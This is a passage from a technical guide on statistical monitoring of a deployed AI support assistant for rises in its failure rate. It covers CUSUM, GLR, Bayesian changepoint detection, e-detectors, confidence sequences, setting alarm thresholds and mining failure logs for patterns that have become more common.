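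However, $e^h$ is only a lower limit on the average run length, which is far greater when failures are rare. At a 2% failure rate, the sum leaves zero about once every 110 conversations, and each time it has roughly a 1 in 7,000 chance of reaching 9.21 before it returns to zero. False alarms are therefore about 770,000 conversations apart, or about two years at 1,000 conversations a day. By the same calculation, a threshold of about 4.9 is enough for an average run length of 10,000, and it cuts the mean delay to about 160 conversations.

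When both monitors have the same false-alarm rate, CUSUM detects this rise sooner on average than a 500-conversation window. By a rough calculation, the window has a false alarm about every 30,000 conversations, and CUSUM matches that rate with a threshold of about 6. Its mean delay is then roughly 200 conversations, compared with about 245 for the window. The advantage is modest, but this is also the change CUSUM was designed for. The delays of 344 for CUSUM and 235 for the window don't show that the window is better, because they come from very different false-alarm rates and the 235 is not a mean delay.

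### In what sense CUSUM is optimal

E. S. Page, a statistician at Cambridge, proposed CUSUM in 1954 for quality control in factories. According to Veeravalli and Banerjee, he wanted a simple scheme that performed well and did not try to prove it was the best.

In *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, Lorden (1971) judged a detector by its worst-case delay, which is the longest mean delay over every possible change time and every possible series of outcomes before the change. For CUSUM, the worst case is a change that comes when the sum is at zero, since the sum then has the furthest to climb. Lorden proved that the ratio of CUSUM's worst-case delay to the best possible one approaches 1 as the required average run length grows. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work, calls this the first optimality result for the problem.

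Moustakides (1986) proved in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions* that CUSUM is exactly optimal, where the earlier result was only approximate. No other detector with the same average run length has a shorter worst-case delay by Lorden's measure, even when false alarms are fairly frequent.

Other measures favour other detectors. The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure adds up the evidence for every possible starting date, whereas CUSUM keeps only the strongest. *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (2009) explains that Shiryaev–Roberts has the shortest average delay for a change in the distant future. This measure may be more relevant for an assistant that has run without trouble for months. Veeravalli and Banerjee show that the ratio of the two procedures' delays approaches one as false alarms become rarer,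 so the choice between them matters much less than the choice of $f_0$ and $f_1$.

### When the assumptions fail

The proofs by Lorden and Moustakides assume that outcomes are independent and that the operator knows their distribution both before and after the change. None of these assumptions quite holds for a support assistant.

The normal rate is an estimate. If the true rate is 2.5%, a CUSUM designed for 2% with a threshold of 9.21 has an average run length of about 60,000 conversations, instead of the 770,000 it would have at 2%. With a baseline of 1,000 conversations, the estimated rate has a standard error of 0.44 percentage points, so an error of half a point is quite possible.

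A cautious operator could assume only that the normal rate is at most 2.5%. Ram and Ramdas (2026) show in *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* that the shortest achievable delay then depends on the divergence between the new distribution and the closest distribution that counts as normal. For a rise to 6%, this divergence is 0.018 if the normal rate can be anything up to 2.5%, compared with 0.027 if it is exactly 2%, so the delay grows by almost half. Ram and Ramdas also prove that a detector can attain the shortest delay for outcomes or scores within known bounds, as the required average run length grows.

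In *Sequential change-point detection when unknown parameters are present in the pre-change distribution*, Mei (2006) fixes the detection delay for one particular new distribution and looks for the detector with the fewest false alarms, which reverses the usual problem. This may suit an operator who is unsure of the normal failure rate but knows that a 6% rate must not last more than a day.

Dependence between failures does even more damage. If failures always come in pairs but the overall rate stays at 2%, each pair adds 2.2 to the sum at once. The average run length between false alarms then falls from 770,000 conversations to about 16,000. Veeravalli and Banerjee report that Lai extended CUSUM to dependent data by replacing $f_0$ and $f_1$ with probabilities that depend on earlier outcomes. Xie proposes a similar approach for language models. Lai's version is still close to optimal when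 false alarms are rare, but the operator needs a model of the dependence. Recording one outcome per session is simpler and removes the dependence within sessions.

### A rise to 3% when CUSUM is designed for 6%

The operator also has to guess the new failure rate. Suppose that it is 3%, but the CUSUM is the one designed for 6%. The average step is then

$$0.03 \times 1.099 - 0.97 \times 0.042 \approx -0.007,$$

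so the sum still tends to fall. The steps of this CUSUM balance at a failure rate of about 3.65%, and it treats any lower rate as closer to normal than to faulty. An alarm depends on a chance run of failures, which takes about 9,000 conversations on average with a threshold of 9.21. The assistant would fail half as often again as it should for nine days.

A CUSUM designed for 3% adds 0.405 for each failure and subtracts 0.010 for each success. A threshold of about 7.2 gives it the same average run length of 770,000. It detects the rise to 3% after about 2,900 conversations and a rise to 6% after about 490. The CUSUM designed for 6% detects the rise to 6% after about 320. In this example, designing for too large a change delays detection by 6,000 conversations, while designing for too small a change delays it by 170.

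*Change Detection Algorithms* lists three ways to choose the design value: the smallest change that could occur, the most likely one, or the one that would be worst to miss. For a failure rate, the smallest rise that would justify an investigation is usually the safest choice. Veeravalli and Banerjee describe research that supports this. If the new distribution could be any member of a known group, one can often design CUSUM for the member hardest to detect. In some cases the resulting detector clearly beats the more flexible method described next, though it is not the fastest for every possible change.

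### Estimating the new rate from the data

The generalised likelihood ratio test, or GLR, does not need the new failure rate in advance. For every possible starting date, it calculates the failure rate since then and uses this in place of a guess. If $n$ conversations since some date have a failure rate $\hat p$ above the normal rate $p_0$, the evidence for a change at that date is

$$n\left[\hat p\,\ln\frac{\hat p}{p_0} + (1-\hat p)\ln\frac{1-\hat p}{1-p_0}\right].$$

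The test statistic is the largest of these values over all starting dates. The expression in brackets is the divergence between the observed failure rate and the normal rate, so the test adapts to the size of the change. With a normal rate of $p_0$ = 2%, the evidence reaches 9.21 after about 344 conversations if the failure rate rises to 6%, or about 4,200 if it rises to 3%.

Lorden also proposed this test in the same 1971 paper. Veeravalli and Banerjee report that, for a broad class of distributions and every size of change, its delay approaches the best possible with the new distribution known in advance, but only in the limit of rare false alarms. In practice, random data can trigger the GLR in more ways than CUSUM, so the GLR needs a higher threshold for the same average run length. A related method averages the likelihood ratio over a range of possible new rates, using weights the operator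 chooses, and has similar guarantees.

Both methods need more memory than CUSUM, which stores only one number, because the best estimate of the new rate differs for each starting date. Lai's window-limited versions solve this by considering only recent starting dates. The limit must be longer than the detection delay for the smallest change of interest. At a threshold of 9.21, a limit of 5,000 conversations is enough for a rise to 3%, but a rise to 2.5% would need nearly 16,000.

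The test takes little computation when failures are rare. A stretch that begins with a success always gives weaker evidence of a rise in the failure rate than the same stretch without that success, so the test only needs to consider starting points where a failure occurred. At a 2% failure rate, 30,000 conversations contain about 600 of these.

### A probability for the time since the last change

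CUSUM and the GLR produce a number to compare with a threshold. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, instead calculate a probability for each possible number of observations since the last change, which they call the run length, $r_t$. This is different from the average run length between false alarms. Fearnhead and Liu developed the method independently in the same year, according to *Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection* (2013).

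The operator supplies two assumptions. One is the hazard rate $H$, the chance that a change comes at any given observation. The other is a prior distribution for the failure rate after a change. When a new outcome $x_t$ arrives, each possible run length either grows by one or ends. The probabilities are proportional to

$$P(r_t = r+1) \propto P(r_{t-1}=r)\;P(x_t \mid r)\;(1-H),$$

$$P(r_t = 0) \propto \sum_r P(r_{t-1}=r)\;P(x_t \mid r)\;H.$$

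Here $P(x_t \mid r)$ is the probability of the new outcome, given the data in a run of length $r$. Dividing by the total makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the prior counts as 50 imaginary conversations with one failure. A run of 10,000 conversations with 200 failures gives a 2% chance that the next one fails. A run that started 50 conversations ago and has three failures gives (1 + 3)/(50 + 50), or 4%. A failure in the next conversation doubles the short run's probability relative to the long run's, while a success lowers it by about 2%. After a real change, the failures gradually shift the probability towards runs that began near the change.

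The list of possible run lengths grows with every observation. Adams and MacKay suggest discarding very long run lengths whose total probability is below a threshold such as 0.0001. The average computation per observation then depends on the typical time between changes rather than the length of the record.

Adams and MacKay tried the method on 4,050 measurements from the drilling of a well, Dow Jones returns from 1972 to 1975, and the dates of British coal-mining disasters between 1851 and 1962. In the drilling data, the run length dropped to zero where the average jumped. These are demonstrations rather than tests, because Adams and MacKay did not measure false alarms or detection delays, and nobody knows the true change points in such records.

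The output is easy for an operator to interpret, for example "an 80% chance that behaviour changed within the last 500 conversations". The method also keeps running after a change, so it can detect a recovery or a second fault. But the probability is only as reliable as the two assumptions behind it, and it does not translate into an average run length. An operator who wants to raise alarms from it still has to measure how often those alarms occur in normal data.

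The hazard rate may not need to be set precisely. *Change Detection Algorithms* tests a simpler Bayesian detector on simulated data with a true hazard rate of 0.05. A setting of 0.001, which is 50 times too low, was acceptable, but 0.9 was not. A rough guess such as one change per 10,000 conversations may therefore be good enough, though the test was a single example with a large, obvious change.

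### Dating the change after the alarm

An alarm comes later than the change, and the operator needs the date of the change to look for its cause. CUSUM gives an estimate of that date without extra computation. *Change Detection Algorithms* shows that the change most likely began at the first observation after the sum was last at zero, which is the fourth conversation in the twelve-mark example.

The estimated date of the change is fairly rough. If the failure rate rises from 2% to 6%, placing the change one conversation too late lowers the log-likelihood by 0.027 on average, and placing it one conversation too early lowers it by 0.019. A date is 20 times less likely than the true one when its log-likelihood is lower by ln(20), or about 3. That corresponds to an error of about 110 conversations on the late side or 160 on the early side. At 1,000 conversations a day, the operator can therefore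 expect to date the change to within a few hours. Waiting for more data hardly narrows this range, because only the outcomes close to the change help to date it.

Offline segmentation does better if the new rate differs from the design value or if there was more than one change. With a single change, the operator tries every possible date, calculates the failure rate before and after it, and keeps the date that makes the whole record most probable. For a segment with $n$ conversations and $k$ failures, the logarithm of that probability is

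$$k\ln\frac{k}{n} + (n-k)\ln\frac{n-k}{n},$$

and the operator adds the values for the two segments.

When the record may contain several changes, adding segments never makes the fit worse, so the usual solution is to subtract a penalty from the fit for each change point. Suppose the record covers 20,000 conversations and the penalty is 10, which is close to ln(20,000). Giving a separate segment to a fault that raised the failure rate to 6% for 1,500 conversations improves the fit by about 1,500 × 0.027, or 40. That exceeds the combined penalty of 20 for the fault's start and end, so the segmentation includes it. A fault with the same failure rate that lasted only 200 conversations improves the fit by about 5, so the segmentation omits it. The operator might still find that short fault in a slice where it was more concentrated.

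### Detecting where a hallucination begins

Change-point detection can also work inside a single response. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, treats the moment a language model starts making things up as a change point. The observations are tokens, the words or parts of words the model produces one at a time. The delay is the number of unsupported tokens a user sees before the alarm.

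Itkin used RAGTruth, a collection of model answers in which human annotators marked the hallucinated passages. The test set has 2,700 answers, and 943 of them contain at least one hallucination. Each token came with 33 measurements, including text statistics, the generating model's own probabilities, and the output of a model that judges whether one text follows from another.

He first estimated the shortest delay any detector could achieve. The measurements for one hallucinated token supply about 3.5 units of evidence on average, so for an average run length of 100 tokens, the limit is about ln(100)/3.5, or 1.3 tokens. This figure is rough because the formula holds for long average run lengths, and 100 is short. Successive measurements are also correlated, so the true limit is probably higher. A different way of estimating the evidence gave 1.6 tokens.

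All the detectors were far slower than this. A standard CUSUM that modelled the measurements as Gaussian took about 41 tokens. The table shows four of the others at the same average run length of 100 tokens.

| Detector | Mean delay when it caught the onset | Share of onsets caught |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, one token at a time | 30.8 tokens | 31% |
| Boosted decision trees, one token at a time | 17.9 tokens | 40% |
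| Recurrent network with a threshold | 13.4 tokens | 30% |
| Recurrent network with CUSUM | 11.5 tokens | 24% |

The Gaussian CUSUM did badly because its likelihood ratio was based on the wrong assumption that each of the 33 measurements follows a bell curve and varies independently of the others. The sum therefore collected noise, and adding more measurements made it worse. The learned CUSUM replaces this ratio with a score from a recurrent network, which reads the tokens in order and retains information about earlier ones. Itkin trained the network on the human marks to estimate whether each token is hallucinated, so it did not need a formula for the distributions.

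Most of the improvement came from better scores for each token. Replacing the linear classifier with decision trees reduced the delay by 12.9 tokens, and adding CUSUM to the trees reduced it by another 4.5. The further gain of 1.9 tokens from the recurrent network could be due to chance.

Itkin also explains why even the best detector fell short of the limit. For any score, the delay is approximately the logarithm of the average run length divided by the evidence the score captures per token. The network's score captured 0.78 of the 3.5 units, which predicts a delay of 5.9 tokens. He attributes the rest of the delay, from 5.9 to 11.5 tokens, to correlation between successive scores and the short time available for detection.

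These delays overstate the detectors' overall performance because they exclude missed onsets. When Itkin counted each miss as the longest possible delay, the average was 56 to 66 tokens. The false-alarm rate was also very high. The test answers average about 126 tokens, so an average run length of 100 means roughly one false alarm per clean answer. A product that interrupted users that often would be unusable, and with a stricter threshold the detectors would probably miss even more onsets. These results come from one collection of answers and may differ elsewhere.

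Running CUSUM on passes and failures avoids the Gaussian detector's problem, because there are only two outcomes and the operator has to specify only two rates. The problem returns with richer data, such as a judge's ratings on several scales. For such data, Itkin's results suggest improving the score given to each observation before improving how the detector accumulates those scores.

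## Setting alarm thresholds for data that are checked continuously

A threshold that suits a single test gives too many false alarms when a monitor repeats the test every day. At the 5% level, a test on unchanged data gives a false alarm one time in twenty, so the chance of at least one over 30 independent daily tests is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. Testing many slices also adds false alarms. An operator who tests 200 unchanged slices a day at the 1% level gets two a day on average.

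*Who Drifted* (2026) measured how often repeated testing causes false alarms in streams of scores from judges. It tested a recent window against a baseline at the 5% significance level after every observation, which it describes as the industry's usual practice. This gave a false alarm on 75% of the unchanged streams from one dataset and 67% from another. A Page–Hinkley test with a calibrated threshold kept false alarms at the chosen level but missed one subtle change.

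### Overlapping windows and many slices

Tests on overlapping windows are not independent. Suppose an operator tests the last seven days of data every day for 30 days at the 5% level. Consecutive windows share six days, so one unlucky day can set off several alarms in a row. The chance of at least one false alarm is therefore below the 79% expected from 30 independent tests, but it is still at least 23%, because five of the windows have no days in common.

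Windows overlap much more when the monitor checks after every conversation. The online shop's support assistant normally fails in 2% of conversations, and about 0.3% of its 500-conversation windows exceed the 3.88% limit by chance. If the windows were independent, a false alarm would occur about every 330 conversations. The actual interval is roughly 30,000 conversations, because neighbouring windows share 499 conversations and so the windows over the limit come in long runs.

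With many slices, the simplest correction is to divide the acceptable false-alarm rate by the number of slices. If 200 slices are each tested daily and one false alarm every 50 days is acceptable, each test can have a false-alarm probability of only 1 in 10,000. On a bell curve, that puts the alarm limit at 3.7 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.3 for a 1% probability.

Small slices need an exact calculation instead of the bell curve. For a slice with 100 conversations a day that normally averages two failures, the bell curve would set the alarm threshold at eight failures. Eight or more failures occur by chance on 0.09% of days, nine times as often as intended, so the threshold has to be ten. If the slice's failure rate then rises to 6%, the alarm takes 13 days on average to go off. With only 20 slices to test, a threshold of eight would be enough, and the alarm would take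 four days. An operator should therefore record many fields but run daily tests on only the few slices where a fault is most likely or most harmful.

### Simulating a stream with no change

Simulation is usually the most accurate way to set a threshold. The operator generates a stream with the normal failure rate, runs the monitor on it with all its windows and slices, and records the time to the first alarm. The mean of this time over many such streams is the average run length, and the operator adjusts the threshold until it is acceptable. The standard deviation of run lengths is typically about equal to their mean, so 1,000 streams give the average run length with a standard error of about 3%.

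Real data make a better simulation than random zeros and ones. The operator can draw whole sessions at random from a period without known faults, which preserves the mix of traffic and any bunching of failures within sessions. If the failure rate also varies from day to day, drawing whole days is better.

The result is reliable only if the assumption about normal behaviour is accurate. A small error in the normal rate can make false alarms many times as frequent, so the operator should repeat the simulation with a slightly higher rate. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022) point out in *E-detectors* that even a valid threshold is hard to calculate when normal behaviour keeps changing and there is no large record of it.

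### Using a bound

The probability of a false alarm over many checks can be bounded without simulation. If each check has a false-alarm probability of at most α, the probability of at least one false alarm in $n$ checks is at most $n\alpha$, however much the checks overlap. Thirty daily tests at 0.16% each keep the total below 5%. The same bound implies an average run length of at least about 1/(2α) checks. For the 500-conversation window, this guarantees an average run length of only about 170 conversations, while the actual value is near 30,000. The exponential bound for CUSUM is similarly loose when failures are rare.

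If monitoring has no end date, the operator has to divide the 5% allowance among an unlimited number of checks. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) compares two ways of doing so. One halves the allowance at each check, so by the 30th check the limit is 6.5 standard deviations from normal. The other makes the allowance at check $i$ proportional to $1/i^2$, which gives a limit of 4.0 at the same check. With halving, more data doesn't make the test more sensitive, because the required number of standard deviations grows as fast as the standard error shrinks. Both corrections were less sensitive than the method described next.

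### Confidence sequences and e-processes

An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 95% chance of containing the true failure rate if it is computed once, at a time chosen in advance. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each new observation, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true rate. The operator can therefore check the intervals and stop at any time without weakening the guarantee.

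The usual construction imagines a gambler who bets against the claim that the failure rate is at most $p_0$. GLIDE's *Monitors*, part of the manual for a Python library that measures the quality of AI systems, explains it in this way. The gambler starts with one unit of money, and each outcome $x_t$ between 0 and 1 multiplies it by

$$L_t = 1 + b\,(x_t - p_0),$$

where $b$ sets the size of the bet. If the failure rate really is at most $p_0$, the gambler cannot expect to gain. For $p_0$ = 2% and $b$ = 2.04, a failure multiplies the money by 3 and a success multiplies it by 0.959. At a 2% failure rate the average factor is 0.02 × 3 + 0.98 × 0.959 = 1, and at a lower rate it is below 1.

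The gambler's money is an e-process, a non-negative running quantity whose expected value is at most 1 whenever one stops, provided that the claim under test is true. Under that claim, the chance that an e-process ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ (Ville's inequality). So if the gambler's money reaches 20, either the failure rate is above 2% or an event with at most a 5% chance has occurred. To get a confidence sequence, one bets against every possible failure rate at once and keeps the rates against which the money has stayed below 20.

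Podkopaev and Ramdas tested this on simulated outcomes with a true rate of 60%. As data arrived, they repeatedly calculated an ordinary lower limit for the rate, designed to be wrong 10% of the time. The limit had soon been wrong at least once in more than 10% of streams. With a limit based on betting, that share never exceeded 10%.

### From e-processes to e-detectors

A single e-process is a poor detector of later changes. Like a CUSUM without its floor at zero, the gambler loses almost everything during a long normal period and has to win it back after a change. Shin and colleagues solve this by starting a new gambler, with one new unit of money, at every conversation. The gamblers' total is then

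$$M_t = L_t\,(M_{t-1} + 1), \qquad M_0 = 0.$$

After $t$ normal conversations the gamblers have put in $t$ units, so their expected total is at most $t$. The total is an e-detector, meaning that at any stopping time its expected value is at most the expected stopping time. The operator raises an alarm when the total reaches 1/α. The expected total at the alarm is therefore at least 1/α and at most the expected time of the alarm, so the average run length is at least 1/α. This proof requires no simulation and no large-sample assumption.

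With the bets above, $M_t$ is the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, which sums all the gamblers' money. For a threshold of 10,000, its average run length is between 10,000 and 30,000 conversations, because the game is exactly fair at 2% and the last failure can at most triple the total. CUSUM uses only the richest gambler's money, and its average run length at the same threshold is 770,000 conversations. Shin and colleagues recommend the sum when the operator uses the guaranteed threshold, because the sum never raises the alarm later than CUSUM.

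The best bet size depends on the new failure rate, which the operator does not know. The operator can instead run four e-detectors with different bet sizes and average them, because an average of e-detectors is also an e-detector. At worst, only one of the four grows, and it must reach 40,000 for the average to reach 10,000. This takes about 50 more conversations when the failure rate rises to 6%. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022), a review, notes that the number of e-detectors needed depends on the threshold and on the gap between normal and changed behaviour.

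Shin and colleagues illustrate the method with the points margins of the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team from 2010 to 2018. They assumed only that no margin exceeded 80 points and that the team's average margin had been −1 or lower. The detector, set to an average run length of at least 1,000 games (more than ten seasons), raised an alarm in the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had rejoined the team. This single example with a well-known change shows how to apply the method, but not how quickly it usually detects a change. Zhou and colleagues use the same construction for streams of text, and know of no earlier e-detector for a single stream of that kind.

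### Limiting how often false alarms occur, or whether one ever occurs

An e-detector with a threshold of 1/α limits how often false alarms occur, while a confidence sequence limits the chance that one ever occurs, which is much stricter. Shin and colleagues show that an e-detector can also meet the stricter limit if the gamblers' starting money adds up to no more than one unit, which means later gamblers have to start with very little.

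For example, the gambler at conversation $j$ could start with $1/(j(j+1))$. If the assistant's failure rate rises to 6% after 10,000 conversations, the gambler who starts at that moment needs about 800 conversations to reach 20. If the rise comes after 100,000 conversations, the gambler who starts then needs about 970. The delay grows with the logarithm of the time before the change. The ordinary e-detector with a threshold of 10,000 needs at most about 340 conversations, however late the change comes.

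The stricter limit makes sense for a trial of fixed length, or when an alarm would lead straight to withdrawing a product. For a support desk that will run for years and can investigate an occasional false alarm, it is more practical to limit how often false alarms occur.

### Monitoring against a tolerated failure rate

Some changes are too small to justify action. Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore test whether the failure rate exceeds the baseline by more than a tolerated amount ε. They calculate an upper limit $U$ for the baseline's failure rate and a confidence sequence's lower limit $L_t$ for the failure rate since monitoring began, and raise an alarm when

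$$L_t > U + \varepsilon.$$

If the limits have error probabilities $\delta_S$ and $\delta_T$, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most $\delta_S + \delta_T$. The method requires correct labels for at least some cases, though the labels can arrive late. Scores must lie within known bounds and cases must be independent, but their distribution can keep changing.

In one test, a small neural network read handwritten digits, and an alarm was set to detect a rise of ten percentage points in its error rate. Clean images did not raise the error rate. Among the distorted images, only shifted ones were consistently harmful, although a person would find them the easiest to read. In another test, on photographs with three levels of fog, only the thickest fog consistently caused an unacceptable loss of accuracy. A monitor that reacted to any change in the images would have raised alarms about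 harmless changes too.

The weakness of $L_t$ is that it rises slowly when a change comes after a long normal period, because it refers to the average since monitoring began.

GLIDE's *Monitoring a deployed system for drift* simulates 50 weeks of 100 conversations each, with an alarm level of 30% for hallucinations. When the true rate stayed at 28%, computing a fresh confidence interval each week gave false alarms in weeks 11, 16, 21 and 50, while the anytime-valid monitor gave none. In a second run, the true rate began to climb after week 15 and passed 30% in week 18. The anytime-valid monitor did not raise an alarm until week 38, when the true rate was about 55%, even though it was set to allow a generous 30% chance of ever giving a false alarm.

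GLIDE suggests averaging over recent batches only. Podkopaev and Ramdas instead describe starting a new test at every observation and raising an alarm when any of the tests does. The average run length is then at least 1/δ observations, where δ is each test's error probability. A δ of 5% guarantees an average of only 20 observations, so an operator who wants 10,000 would need a δ of 1 in 10,000.

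### Combining many judge scores with a few human marks

Human marks are scarce, and judges make mistakes. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use the same alarm rule but estimate the failure rate in each period from both sources:

$$\hat R = \bar h + \eta\,(\bar g_N - \bar g_n).$$

Here $\bar h$ is the failure rate that humans found in $n$ conversations, $\bar g_n$ is the judge's rate for the same conversations, and $\bar g_N$ is its rate for $N$ others. If the judge flags 6% of the conversations that humans checked but 8% of the others, the human sample probably contained too few failures, and the formula raises the estimate. The estimate is unbiased however inaccurate the judge is, as long as the human sample is random and the weight η comes only from earlier data.

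The gain depends on the judge. The judge from earlier flags 80% of failures and 5% of good conversations. If humans mark 50 of the day's 1,000 conversations, the best weight for this judge's scores is 0.23 by Zhang and colleagues' variance formula. At that weight, the scores reduce the variance about as much as ten extra human marks would. With a weight of 1, the variance would be 2.8 times that of the human marks alone. This judge seemed much more valuable when it marked all traffic by itself, but that calculation assumed its error rates would never change. Prediction-powered monitoring does not need this assumption, but it loses most of the judge's advantage.

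The published improvements are also modest. Zhang and colleagues monitored a small language model that answered questions, with one human label and 15 judge labels at each step. They introduced harder questions at step 200, and the risk passed the tolerated level at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500 with both kinds of label and at about step 530 with human labels alone. In a comparison of judges, the alarm came at step 450 with GPT-4.1 and at step 509 with the weakest judge. On images, the risk passed the limit at step 600, and the alarms came at about steps 760 and 800. These tests allowed a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm, which many operators would find too high.

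The anytime-valid monitors seem to keep their false-alarm guarantee, but they may be too conservative. GLIDE's *Scientific Validity of PPI Mean Monitoring* allowed a 20% chance of a false alarm, and the monitors raised almost none in 250 simulated streams without drift. Being this conservative also makes them slower to detect drift.

### Failures that come in bunches

Responses within a session are rarely independent. Suppose an operator marks every response, each session has $m$ responses, and the outcomes of any two in the same session have correlation ρ. The variance of the failure rate is then

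$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

times its value for independent responses. With sessions of ten and ρ = 0.1, the factor is 1.9. The standard deviation grows by the square root of this, so limits must be about 1.4 times as far from the normal rate. For a window of 5,000 responses and a normal rate of 2%, the three-standard-deviation limit moves from 2.59% to 2.82%. Without this adjustment, the window would exceed its limit by chance about 11 times as often.

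Even a correlation of 0.1 means that after one failure, any other response in the session has a 12% chance of failing instead of 2%. With sessions of 50 responses, the variance of the failure rate would be 5.9 times as large as with independent outcomes. An operator can also measure the total effect of dependence from past data. At 1,000 conversations a day and a 2% failure rate, independent outcomes would give daily rates with a standard deviation of 0.44 percentage points. If the observed standard deviation in normal months is 0.61 points, the variance is 1.9 times as large.

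Xie considers anytime-valid methods a natural fit for language models because people use the models repeatedly and choose each prompt after seeing the last answer. However, dependence is still a problem. Podkopaev and Ramdas assume independent cases. Shin and colleagues do not, but the bets above are fair only if each response has at most a 2% chance of failing given everything that came before. That chance is 12% after a failure in the same session, so the gamblers can make money even though nothing has changed. The operator can avoid this by betting once per session on the share of that session's responses that failed, as long as sessions do not affect one another.

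### Choosing a tolerable false-alarm rate

The best false-alarm rate depends on what an investigation costs and what a delay costs. Let $A$ be the average run length, $c$ the cost of investigating a false alarm, $k$ the extra cost per conversation while a fault lasts, and $T$ the mean number of conversations between faults. A good detector's delay is roughly $\ln(A)/D$, where $D$ is the divergence between faulty and normal behaviour. The cost per conversation is then

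$$\frac{c}{A} + \frac{k}{T}\,\frac{\ln A}{D}, \qquad\text{which is lowest at}\qquad A = \frac{c\,T\,D}{k}.$$

Suppose an investigation costs $400, a fault occurs every 100,000 conversations, and it raises the failure rate from 2% to 6%. If each failure costs the shop $20, then $k$ is $0.80 and the best average run length is about 1.3 million conversations, or more than three years of traffic. Making false alarms rarer adds little to the losses from a fault in this case, because multiplying the average run length by ten delays detection by fewer than 90 conversations. If each failure costs $2,000, the best average run length is about 13,000 conversations, or one false alarm every 13 days.

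In the second case there are seven or eight false alarms for every real fault, and staff may stop taking alarms seriously, which the formula doesn't account for. As a quick first check after each alarm, reviewers could grade the next 200 conversations and start a full investigation only if at least eight failed. That would dismiss about 95% of false alarms and keep about nine in ten real ones. The conversations have to be new, because those that triggered the alarm contain an unusual number of failures even when the alarm is false.

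## Mining recent failures for patterns that have become more common

Pattern mining counts the features that failures have in common and lists those that have become more common than in the baseline. There are thousands of these counts and they are small, so an operator has to give more weight to recent data without mistaking chance variation for a real increase.

### From logs to patterns

The simplest pattern is a set of attributes, such as {prompt version 14, order-lookup tool, timeout}. An interaction contains the pattern if it has all the attributes in the set. The number of possible patterns grows quickly with the number of fields. Six fields with ten values each allow 60 single attributes, 1,500 pairs, 20,000 triples, and almost 1.8 million patterns of any size.

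The order of actions also matters for an agent that takes many steps. A coding agent that reads a file and then edits it uses the same tools as one that edits first and reads afterwards, but the second pattern is more worrying. Stella Laurenzo found a shift of this kind in her Claude Code sessions.

Some failures don't show up in any log field. An invented refund policy looks like any other answer in the logs, so a person or a model has to read the transcript and label it. The labels should come from a fixed list, because a model that makes up its own might write "fabricated policy" one week and "wrong refund terms" the next, and the miner would report that one pattern had vanished and another had appeared. Similarly, software that clusters transcripts by similarity needs to sort the recent and baseline transcripts into the same set of clusters.

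Labelling errors make growth look smaller, just as a judge's errors do. Suppose the labelling model catches 80% of conversations with an invented policy but wrongly labels 0.5% of the others as having one. A tenfold rise, from 0.2% to 2% of conversations, will then look like a roughly threefold rise, from 0.66% to 2.1%.

### Support and the growth ratio

The support of a pattern is the share of interactions in which it occurs. Frequent-pattern mining lists every pattern whose support reaches a chosen minimum. The classic algorithm, Apriori, counts single attributes first, then counts pairs made from the frequent ones, and continues with larger sets. It can skip most combinations because adding an attribute to a pattern can never raise its support. If fewer than 1% of conversations use the order-lookup tool, no pattern that includes the tool can reach 1%.

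Support over a whole dataset is a poor guide to recent change. Takahashi, Takayasu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Exact Mining of Dense Patterns via Direct Evaluation of Local Interval Frequency* that a high minimum support excludes patterns that occur often but only for a short time, while a low minimum lets in many patterns that are not concentrated in any period.

Suppose the online shop's support assistant looks up an order and then invents a refund policy in 20 of its first 10,000 conversations and in 10 of the next 500. The pattern's lifetime support is 30/10,500, or 0.29%, so a miner with a 1% minimum does not list it. But its support in the recent 500 conversations is 2%, compared with 0.2% in the baseline, so the growth ratio is 10. If the assistant kept making this mistake in 2% of conversations, lifetime support would not reach 1% until 8,000 conversations, or eight days, after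 the change.

A ratio of such small counts is imprecise. With 10 recent and 20 earlier occurrences, the 95% confidence interval for the growth ratio runs from about 5 to 21. A pattern that never occurred in the baseline has an infinite growth ratio after a single recent occurrence, so ranking by growth ratio alone would put chance occurrences at the top of the list. The miner should also require a minimum number of recent occurrences.

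### Growth by chance among thousands of patterns

If nothing had changed, 500 conversations would contain one occurrence of this pattern on average. The probability of ten or more is

$$\sum_{k=10}^{500}\binom{500}{k}\,0.002^k\,0.998^{500-k} \approx 1.0\times10^{-7},$$

or about 1 in 10 million. This calculation treats the baseline support of 0.2% as exact. A safer one takes the 30 occurrences as given and asks how often at least ten would fall among the last 500 of 10,500 conversations by chance. The answer is about 1 in 1.4 million.

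The miner also tested other patterns. If it considered 10,000 candidates, all equally rare, the chance that at least one would grow this much by accident is at most 10,000 times the chance for a single pattern. This upper bound is 0.1% by the first calculation and 0.7% by the second, so the growth remains convincing.

Smaller increases are not significant after the correction. If a pattern is expected to occur once, the probability of four or more occurrences is 1.9%, which would count as significant in a single test. But among 10,000 unchanged patterns, about 190 would occur that often by chance. To keep the chance of any false report below 5%, the probability threshold for each pattern must be 5 in a million, which requires at least nine occurrences. If the operator repeats the search daily with this threshold, there will be a false report about every three months.

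The number of candidates must include patterns that the miner dropped because they were rare in the recent window. If the miner first selects the 20 patterns with the most growth and then corrects for only 20 tests, the correction is far too weak, because the selection has already favoured patterns that grew by luck.

Correcting for 20 tests is valid if the operator tests those 20 patterns on new data. Six occurrences in the next 500 conversations are then enough for significance, and a pattern with a true support of 2% has a 93% chance of occurring at least six times. Waiting for the new data delays detection by half a day.

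One fault usually makes many patterns more common. If the invented policies come from prompt version 14, the label, the version, the pair, and every larger set containing them may all appear on the list. It helps to group patterns that occur in mostly the same conversations and show the shortest one first.

### Sliding windows and decayed counts

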